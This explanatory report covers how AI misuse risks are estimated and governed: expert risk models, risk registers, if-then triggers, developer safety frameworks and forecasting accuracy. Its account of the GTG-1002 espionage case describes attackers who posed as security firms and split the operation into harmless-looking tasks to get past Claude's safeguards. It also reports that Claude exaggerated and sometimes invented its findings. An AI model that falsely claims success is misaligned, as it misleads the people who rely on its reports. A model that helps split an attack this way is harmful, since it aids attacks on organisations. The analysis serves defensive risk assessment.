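The researchers combined the estimates by *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values to get one possible total. After many thousands of repetitions, the totals show which results are common and which are rare. Each total uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers is combined with the same pessimist's estimates of their success rates.

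This also avoids a mistake in simply multiplying everyone's best guesses. The best guess for the number of ransomware groups was 10, with a range from 1 to 40. Because the range extends much further upwards than downwards, the average is higher than 10. The researchers' method for quantities uses this formula for the average, where *a* and *b* are the limits and *m* is the most likely value:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

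If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average would be (1 + 40 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. In the study they are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the real calculation is more complicated, but the effect is the same.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected annual harm. The largest relative increase was for phishing by amateurs. The uplift did not consistently rise or fall with the attackers' skill, and no single factor explained most of it across the scenarios. AI models able to solve all the chosen benchmark tasks would increase the harm further.

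Small improvements at individual steps account for much of this. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' most likely values for the chance of success rose from 60% to about 66% for getting into the network and from 50% to about 61% for running the attackers' code. Three later steps rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. If the other steps stay at their baseline values, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 6.4% to about 10%.

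Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The reason the simulated experts gave was that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But the researchers found that part of the decrease came from how the simulated experts set their ranges. Suppose the baseline is 10 groups, with limits of 1 and 40, and a simulated expert's estimate is 12, with limits of 8 and 16. The most likely number rises, but the average falls from 13.5 to 12, only because the new range is narrower. The same fault may have hidden some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios.

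Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can still help people compare and prioritise risks. I'd be more careful about that use too, because the comparison between scenarios depends almost entirely on the simulated experts.

 The phishing result needs the most caution, because it also relies on benchmarks that don't test phishing.

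### Three assumptions behind the figures

The first assumption is that every attacker can use all of the AI model's capabilities. The researchers justify this by pointing out that people still get past the safeguards of leading models, and that open-weight models can be modified. They suggest adding a factor for access once safeguards improve. That factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because criminals without access can still attack without AI. In the invented example, AI adds $8.5 million to a baseline of $5 million. If attackers had a 50% chance of getting full access, the expected harm would be $5 million + 0.5 × $8.5 million = $9.25 million.

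The second assumption is that an attack fails unless every step succeeds. But a gang that steals a company's files and fails to encrypt its computers can still threaten to publish the files, and some ransomware groups now prefer to skip encryption. If the encryption step were unnecessary, the baseline chance of success would rise from 6.4% to 8%, though the damage per attack might be lower. The formula also leaves out attackers who go back and try another route.

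The third is that scores on technical puzzles are evidence of skills such as deception. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away money or access. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the gang could encrypt the victim's files, and they admit that this is a poor fit. One argument from the experts was that models trained heavily on technical work may become much better at coding without becoming much better at writing. For the phishing scenario, a test like the UK AI Security Institute's fraud conversations would probably be more relevant.

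These models also include little reaction from defenders. The researchers left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a few months, but the models estimate annual harm, and a year is long enough for banks and software companies to change a good deal.

The method works especially poorly for attacks that nobody has carried out. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it still gives zero, so experts have to estimate the number of future attackers without a baseline. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want to extend the approach to biological weapons. They point out that the lack of recent attacks limits how high the baseline can be, but is much less useful for estimating how many people would try if AI made such an attack easier.

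### "Current" means October 2025

The setting for "current" AI dates from October 2025. For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the tasks it attempted. The public results for BountyBench didn't yet include newer models, so they used an older OpenAI system that had found 12.5% of the flaws. They acknowledged that this probably made their estimate of current uplift too low.

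Turning a score into a setting also takes some guesswork. The researchers ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, largely with the help of language models. The OpenAI system had solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The researchers treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks, so the experts were judging a somewhat different system from the one tested.

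In late 2026, the "current" results describe AI that is about a year old. Updating them requires newer models' results on individual tasks, not only their overall scores. If a new model solves even the hardest tasks the experts considered, the "saturated" results apply, though the human experts were least certain about those. Beyond that point, the benchmarks can't distinguish stronger models from one another, and the experts would need harder tasks.

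### Are rough numbers better than none?

One argument for numbers is that people can compare them with a limit. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper. A regulator can't enforce a rule against "significant" risk in the same way. Cyber insurers are also pushing for risk to be expressed in money, so that companies can manage it like other business risks, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

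Unlike vague descriptions, numerical estimates can also be checked against later losses. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, the people who built it have to explain why. But this check works only for large effects. The average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million between 2024 and 2025, according to survey figures that the researchers cite. When payments change that much, nobody could tell from a year's losses whether AI had increased the harm by half.

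Estimates of harm can be criticised for false precision, because a figure looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. The ransomware study's table of results, for example, gives one estimate of recovery costs as $279,149.9923, although nobody knows the cost of a future attack to a hundredth of a cent. Rounding would help, but a summary can still leave out an estimate's qualifications, as happened with the Delphi study's percentages.

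A firm limit makes this danger worse. Suppose a regulator blocks any AI model that would raise annual ransomware losses above $1 billion. From the baseline of $102 million, the regulator would allow the model if a panel expected a twofold increase and block it if the panel expected a twentyfold increase. The human and simulated panels differed by about that much, so the choice of panel could determine whether the model is allowed. The aviation limit works better because aircraft engineers, like dam engineers, have records of past failures.

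Describing a risk without numbers leaves the uncertainty in place. An official who calls a risk "moderate" has still guessed about attackers, attempts and damage, but readers can't see those guesses and so can't tell which to dispute. Some researchers prefer broad numerical bands, each covering a factor of ten. These reflect what experts know more accurately than exact figures do, and are often enough to show that one risk is far larger than another.

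The formula is probably most useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the ransomware baseline, increasing only the number of groups from 1 to 40 raises the estimated annual harm from about $10 million to $410 million. Increasing only the number of attempts from 75 to 500 raises it from about $38 million to $256 million. An organiser who wanted a better estimate would therefore learn more by asking the police how many such groups there are than by running another test on an AI model.

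## How is a map of misuse pathways kept up to date and put to use?

A map of misuse pathways describes conditions when the experts finished it, and nobody can reconvene a panel every time a model or a bank's checks change. It is easier to have the experts record their assumptions, and what would change their minds, during the workshop.

### What to record for each pathway

Many organisations already keep a *risk register*, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines as a central, continuously updated document that tracks every identified risk. A register typically gives each risk's level and owner, the indicators to watch and the plans for dealing with it. An entry for a misuse pathway also needs to record what the experts assumed about the attacker and what the attacker still can't do.

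The table shows an invented entry for a minor fraud against an online shop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pathway | A customer fakes a photo of a damaged item with an image generator and claims a refund |
| Assumptions | Most offenders are ordinary customers acting alone, and staff can ask for a short video if they are suspicious |
| Missing capability | A cheap tool that fakes a convincing video of the damage from any angle staff ask for |
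| Observable indicator | How many of 20 faked videos staff accept as genuine |
| Source | A test the shop runs every three months with the latest cheap tools |
| Owner | The head of refunds |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, even if nothing seems to have changed |
| Action | If staff accept more than four fakes, customers must return items worth over $50 before getting a refund |

Because the entry names the missing capability, the owner knows what to watch for and doesn't have to follow all the news about AI. The assumptions need their own line because the entry can become wrong even without a new model. If an organised group started making claims from hundreds of accounts, the shop would face a different kind of attacker, and the video test wouldn't reveal the change.

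The owner has to be someone who can carry out the action. At a workshop that RAND and the organisation Helena held in Washington in January 2026, 22 participants worked in small teams on ways to reduce biological risks from AI. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams also identified, for each measure, who would be responsible, what it depended on and how it could fail. A register could usefully include what each measure depends on and how it could fail. The shop's measure, for example, depends on customers being able to return things cheaply, and it fails if they send back an empty box.

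An entry for a biological weapon would have the same fields, but the organisers would have to restrict who could read it, because its list of missing capabilities would show an attacker what to look for.

### If-then triggers

The last line of the shop's entry is an *if-then trigger*, an observable development that people agree in advance will set off a stated assessment or safeguard. The shop only has to notice when fake videos become convincing, without having to predict when that will happen.

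The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommends this approach for specialised biological tools. Its expert committee, which advises the American government, concluded that existing tools could design toxins, though probably with only local effects. It also judged that the tools had limited ability to make existing pathogens more dangerous and that none could design a virus from scratch. A ban to prevent virus design would restrict a lot of useful research because of something that might be many years away, so the committee proposed watching for signs of it instead.

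The first sign is data, because a biological model needs good measurements to learn from. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment. The committee therefore suggested a chain of triggers. If someone collects a certain dataset, evaluators start checking whether models have gained the related capability, and if one has, they watch for particular uses.

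The responses get stronger further along the chain. If scientists establish clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and disease severity, for instance, evaluators should test whether models can predict severity. If a model could reliably generate a new working virus, evaluators should assess the risk of weapons development, including who could use the technology, how well it would work as a weapon and what could reduce the harm.

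Datasets are probably a less useful warning for general-purpose models. No single dataset would show that a chatbot was about to become good at deceiving an accounts clerk, so people who monitor fraud have to rely more on testing the models and talking to banks.

A month before the committee reported, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, held a workshop in Paris with about 25 experts from government, industry and research. Participants filled in questionnaires before discussing thresholds, research priorities and cooperation in three sessions. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports strong support for if-then triggers with responses defined in advance. The participants wanted specific, measurable indicators rather than broad scenarios. According to the paper, one advantage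 of triggers is that people can act in time even when they can't fully quantify the risk. Experts whose estimates of annual losses differ tenfold may still agree on which development would worry them.

*From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, August 2026) developed the committee's idea by adding an evaluation between the "if" and the "then". One of its seven examples begins with AI agents that can turn a broad biological goal into a detailed work plan. Evaluators would then check whether the agent only suggests ideas or can also order materials and control laboratory instruments. If it can, the laboratory should limit the agent's tools, require a person to approve its actions and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter.

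This extra step avoids treating every agent as equally dangerous. Luhachack and colleagues stress that people using their examples should also consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how confident they are, and what benefits they might lose, rather than treat the examples as a "binary alarm system". One example concerns a benefit of AI: if it greatly shortens the time needed to find a treatment for a new disease, governments should prepare to use it in an emergency.

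But Luhachack and colleagues acknowledge that the examples contain no tested thresholds. One applies when models show "strong" prediction of microbes' traits, and two evaluators could disagree about whether the same results met that description. The shop's limit of four videos out of 20 is also arbitrary, but everyone can tell when staff have passed it.

### Triggers that come too late

A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a bank needs nine months to introduce a new check, and fraudsters usually adopt a new tool about six months after it first works well in tests. If the bank waits until the tool works well, its check will arrive three months late. It could start earlier, when the tool succeeds in a fifth of tests, but then it will sometimes pay for a check it turns out not to need.

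Developers face the same choice when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues recommend a safety margin because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They also recommend pairing each threshold with a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as the share of bypass attempts they must block. Otherwise, a company whose model crosses a threshold can add a weak filter and claim to have responded.

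Some triggers are already out of date when they are written. In one of the 2026 examples, evaluators should act if design tools produce working molecules that don't resemble known ones, because DNA-synthesis screening might miss them. The National Academies committee had already concluded in 2025 that available tools could design toxins that might get past screening, so an entry like this belongs on a list of things to do now.

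A company can also remove a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI set specific capability thresholds in its draft safety framework but dropped them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

### Indicators that stop being informative

An indicator is useful only while it can still change. Bad spelling no longer helps much to identify phishing, and a benchmark that every new model passes is also of little use as a warning.

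Attackers' technical skill may also be becoming a less useful sign of risk. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in *orchestration*, roughly how well they organised models and tools to carry out a whole operation, rather than in technical skill. An investigator who still looked mainly for expert programmers would miss some of the most dangerous people.

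Even the datasets that the National Academies committee wants to watch could become less informative. If developers can train biological models on data generated by other models, a dangerous capability might appear without anyone publishing new measurements. It's therefore safer to record two or three indicators for an important pathway and to replace any whose readings stop varying.

### Nobody has to respond

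The head of refunds can run the test, read the result and change the policy. With biological risks, one organisation may hold the data, another test the models and a third control access to laboratory equipment. Any of them can see a warning and assume somebody else is dealing with it.

The committee addressed its recommendation to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed), but the recommendation isn't binding, and American law doesn't make up for that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, no single federal law on biosafety and biosecurity has enforceable penalties, apart from a programme that covers certain dangerous agents and toxins. Luhachack and colleagues add that continuous evaluation needs money, skilled staff and someone to coordinate it.

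Most developers leave themselves room not to act on their own triggers. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. They gave no company more than 50% for its policy on pausing when safeguards fall short. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that moved away from promising to pause unilaterally.

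### What a real case changes

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company investigated for ten days, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations as it went.

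Based on the pace and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from research to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage doesn't measure how much each side contributed to the result. The attackers had also built the system that divided up the work and passed it to Claude.

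After reading this, someone maintaining a map of cyberattacks should reconsider any entry that assumes a campaign against 30 organisations needs a large team of hackers. They should also reconsider any entry that relies on spotting unusual malicious software, because the group mostly used ordinary open-source tools for testing security.

The case also affects the choice of control point. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. A safeguard that checks each request separately will probably miss this, whereas one that checks an account's activity over time has a better chance of catching it. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic responded by improving its automatic detection of cyber misuse and starting work on earlier warning of autonomous attacks.

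The attackers still had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. A map from late 2025 could therefore sensibly list "reliable reporting without human checks" as a missing capability. A developer could monitor it by counting how often an agent falsely claims success in security tests.

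Later cases can also change the attacker profiles. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. CyberScoop reports that in one operation, Chinese undergraduates produced tools to exploit software flaws, and that Anthropic believes AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. A workshop that assumed only state teams could do such work should at least reconsider that assumption.

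### What a developer can't see

The evidence is too narrow to support the belief that the skill advantage has gone. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and WDBO quotes Anthropic's warning that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but they include only people Anthropic caught.

A developer also sees only its own service. It can't tell whether a banned user has moved to a competitor or downloaded an open-weight model, and it may never learn whether a fraud it helped interrupt went ahead. Anthropic says the GTG-1002 campaign probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. This is plausible, but Anthropic can't confirm it from records of Claude's use. The published report on the campaign also names no victims and includes no technical traces that other defenders could use to check the account.

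The case also does not measure uplift. Without Claude, a well-resourced state group might still have broken into the same handful of organisations, perhaps more slowly, but nobody knows how many it would have reached.

Threat reports are much better evidence that something is possible than that it is common. One well-documented case is enough to cross out a "missing capability", but it isn't a reason to double the estimated number of attacks per year. A rise in published cases may only reflect better detection. To estimate frequency, the map's owner needs figures from police, banks and insurers, and preferably from several developers. The source field should therefore name the service each observation came from.

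### Who has to look for misuse?

Until recently, developers decided for themselves whether to search for misuse. The European Union's AI Act now requires it for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or society. Developers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way.

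The code asks signatories to identify risks through a structured process and to develop scenarios for them. A good misuse workshop could supply much of this material. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may discourage companies from promising to run a specific search every six months, because they can't violate a framework that says only that they "may consider" one. The European code is less open to this problem because it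 sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

The American federal guidance is voluntary and appears not to have been finalized. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is the second draft of a guide from NIST, the government's standards agency, which took comments on it until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no step after that consultation closed, and *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called the guide a draft when it was updated in March 2026.

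### What developers promise to look for

In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of twelve developers. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as their standard. A framework gets 0% for a practice it doesn't mention, 10% for one it barely acknowledges, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% for one it covers in increasing detail, and 100% only for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

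One part of the assessment asks whether a developer commits to *open-ended red teaming* before release, which means searching for risks that nobody has listed yet. A search by the developer's own staff counts for 70% of this score and one by outsiders for 30%. G42 and NVIDIA each got 10% for the first and nothing for the second:

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 0% = 7%

The table also gives the scores for noticing new risks after release, and for the whole framework.

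| Developer | Open-ended search before release | Watching for new risks after release | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 5% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Amazon | 10% | 5% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 11% |
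| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 8% |

Amazon scored highest, at 10%, because its framework suggests that red teaming might reveal new risks. Nine developers scored zero. Most frameworks focus on a few familiar dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a developer could follow its framework fully without ever looking for new kinds of fraud.

These scores measure written commitments, and a developer may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a research paper in 2022, but scored 0% because the framework that was assessed doesn't commit to it. Its threat-intelligence team may well find new kinds of misuse too. A developer can also do less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results.

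The overall scores depend heavily on the weights the researchers chose. Open-ended searching makes up a fifth of the section on identifying risks, which is a quarter of the total, so a developer that went from 0% to 100% on it would gain only five points overall. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, though the researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

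Another criterion is whether a developer has a way to add red teamers' discoveries to its account of how harm could happen. NVIDIA scored 10% and the other eleven developers scored 0%. Workshop organisers therefore can't assume that a developer will update its thresholds when they send it a new misuse pathway. They should agree with the developer beforehand on who will receive the findings and by what date that person will reply.

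## How accurate are the workshops' judgements?

A workshop may find the misuse pathways that later matter, rank them sensibly, and give them realistic probabilities, but doing one of these well doesn't guarantee doing the others well.

How well the 2019 UCL workshop identified and ranked misuses can be checked in hindsight, because its organisers published the ranking and more than seven years have passed. The delegates gave no probabilities, so evidence on the accuracy of probability estimates has to come from other studies.

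### The UCL ranking after seven years

| Crime | Rating in 2019 | Evidence by 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High, ranked first | Large losses and official warnings | Well placed |
| Tailored phishing | High | Works in experiments, total effect unknown | Probably well placed |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | No attack publicly known | Probably too high |
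| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | An AI agent did most of the work in a real spying campaign | Probably too low |

The evidence is clearest for impersonation. In February 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee had paid out about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues were fake. The engineering company Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. In November 2024, FinCEN, the financial crime unit of the US Treasury, told banks that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023. However, the delegates may have been wrong to expect impersonation for money to work best against individuals, not institutions.

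The best evidence on phishing comes from a 2024 experiment in which Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 participants. Personalised emails from an automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic emails got 12%. This supports the delegates' view that AI could automate targeted phishing, but it doesn't show how many criminals use AI this way.

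The delegates rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable, which looks like a mistake so far. The organisers themselves wrote that an attacker would have to override the safety systems, which takes more skill than driving. An attacker can still rent a truck, as the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 did.

The delegates ranked learning-based cyberattacks lower because they were unsure that criminals could carry them out. The GTG-1002 campaign of 2025 removed much of that doubt. The organisers had imagined software that learned by trial and error to probe many systems at once, but GTG-1002 used a language model to run mostly ordinary tools. Whether the workshop predicted GTG-1002 depends on how loosely one reads its description.

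These verdicts are provisional. The delegates looked up to 15 years ahead, so the driverless attack could still happen by 2034. The four crimes were also picked with knowledge of what happened, so they are not a fair sample of the whole list.

Reported incidents are an imperfect measure of crime too. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 299,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing in 2023 and 193,000 in 2024, but reported losses rose from about $19 million to $70 million. These figures could be used to argue that the threat was shrinking or that it was growing, and they don't show how many of the messages were written by AI.

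A sound warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. If carmakers and cities prevent every attack using driverless cars until 2034, the high ranking given to such attacks will look like a false alarm, even if they would have happened without those efforts. Organisers can make the ranking easier to judge later by recording what they expect to happen if nobody adds new defences.

### What the list left out

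The published UCL descriptions never mention AI-generated sexual images, although face-swapped pornography had already been spreading online for over a year. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has been reporting AI-generated images of child sexual abuse since 2023. The UCL list also doesn't include biological or chemical weapons.

The general-purpose model was a larger omission. In their briefing, the organisers called a single system that could tackle many kinds of task "a distant prospect", and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years later. They meant artificial general intelligence, and many people would deny that ChatGPT qualifies. Still, the briefing gave delegates little reason to expect that fraudsters, hackers and blackmailers might soon use the same chatbot.

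A misuse workshop that starts from past incidents could miss new kinds of crime. Conservationists have measured a similar problem with invasive species. Lists of species that might invade a region usually start from those that have already invaded somewhere else, but Hulme cites a finding that more than half of the alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing themselves in another region.

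### Testing probabilities

Researchers can check a workshop's calibration if it produces enough forecasts. Suppose it gives each of 20 unrelated crimes a 20% chance of becoming common within five years. If those figures are correct, about four of the crimes should become common. Eight or more would suggest that the figures were too low, because that would happen only about 3% of the time if they were correct.

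Calibration isn't enough on its own. Someone who gives every crime the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated and no help in choosing between them. Researchers therefore often use the *Brier score*, which also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the version that Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (2018), use for yes-or-no events, it is

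score = 2(p − o)²

where p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

Neither test helps much with rare catastrophes. If the annual chance of a disaster is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the annual chance is five times as high, at 1.5%, the chance of ten years without one is still 86%. A decade without a disaster would therefore do little to show which estimate was better.

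### Forecasts about AI and biology

However, researchers can check the smaller forecasts behind such an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) did this with 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

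The median expert gave 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. In another scenario, where AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers also strengthened their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

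The paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

An error about when a capability will arrive also affects the estimate of risk. A consistent overall estimate is an average of the estimates with and without the capability, weighted by how likely each case is. An expert who puts the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall can't give it more than a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If that expert had been sure it would arrive in time, the overall estimate should have been 1.5%. Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly, but it shows how a panel can underestimate a harm just by expecting a capability too late.

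It isn't clear that experts change their estimates this way. In a later survey of 77 forecasters, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different panels, so they may have had different opinions. The test score may also have seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it.

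Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
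| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They were closer than the superforecasters on how much AI would improve the chance of success. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would make success twice as likely. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

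After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this may not mean they became more accurate, because they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result.

### Underestimating benchmarks

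The Forecasting Research Institute found another large underestimate in a survey from November and December 2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

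A reader's comment on the post makes this look a little less dramatic. The version had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved just one each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total.

Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress earlier, in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Experts gave an average chance of 24.6% to the progress that AI later made on four mathematics and language tests, and superforecasters gave it 9.7%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't underestimating technology in general.

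Experts have underestimated how soon models would pass written tests, but they overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help novices in a laboratory. A facilitator therefore can't correct for these errors by raising every forecast about AI. A workshop should ask about test performance and laboratory help separately, since a misuse pathway may depend on only one of them.

### Where groups go wrong

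Vivid events probably influenced the UCL ranking. The organisers' account of driverless attacks lists the truck and van attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017, which the delegates would have remembered well. Organisers could reduce this influence by showing participants long-run figures first and asking for a reason whenever they depart from the trend. The 2022 tournament gives this approach some support, because individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. However, many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules, and a new kind of misuse has no trend to extend.

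Averaging people's answers removes some of their individual errors. In the tournament, the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. It removes much less of an error that people share. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of r, and all are equally reliable, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

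If the errors of 30 experts have a correlation of 0.3, their average judgement is about as accurate as that of three independent experts. Adding 30 more people with similar training would hardly change this. Organisers should therefore look for people who get their information from different places, and collect their first answers before the briefing. The arithmetic supports this advice, but there is less direct evidence that a more varied panel finds more misuse.

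Like the Delphi study's volunteers, people who attend a misuse workshop may be unusually worried about misuse. The UCL organisers chose delegates partly for their interest in the subject. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biological risk experts in the 2022 tournament generally gave higher chances of catastrophe than superforecasters did. Some of those experts were there because they already studied catastrophic risks.

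Organisers can add generalist forecasters and publish their answers separately from the experts'. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the laboratory trial but less accurate on AI benchmarks. A good forecasting record doesn't show who is right about catastrophes, because accuracy on short-term questions in the tournament had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

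Vague definitions are easier to fix. "Driverless vehicles as weapons" could become "By the end of 2034, will an attacker kill someone in Britain with a vehicle that nobody is driving?" Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, need questions this specific. Hulme reports that these markets have predicted outbreaks of human disease better than other methods, though this may owe as much to the number of people betting as to the wording. A precise question still lets workshop participants find out later if they were wrong, but it can leave out much of what worried them, so organisers should keep the broader description alongside it.

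The IDEA protocol keeps final estimates private, which should reduce deference to rank. Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol on 155 questions about world events, with 150 participants over four years. Most people who changed their answers after the discussion moved towards what later happened. But no control group answered twice without a discussion, so a second attempt alone might have produced the improvement.

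People also became more confident after the discussion, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Those who contributed more comments and sources had better scores, which could mean that discussion helps or that good forecasters take more interest in it.

### Cooke's method

Organisers can also test experts instead of relying on reputation. In 1988, the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about, along with *calibration questions*, which are from the same field and have answers the organisers know or soon will. The organisers then weight each expert's other answers according to their results on the calibration questions.

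Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the scoring in *Expert Elicitation*. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over ten questions, about one true value should fall outside its range. If each range does have a 90% chance of containing the true value, bad luck will produce three or more misses 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is a probability of this kind, so a very low score means that bad luck alone would rarely produce such poor results.

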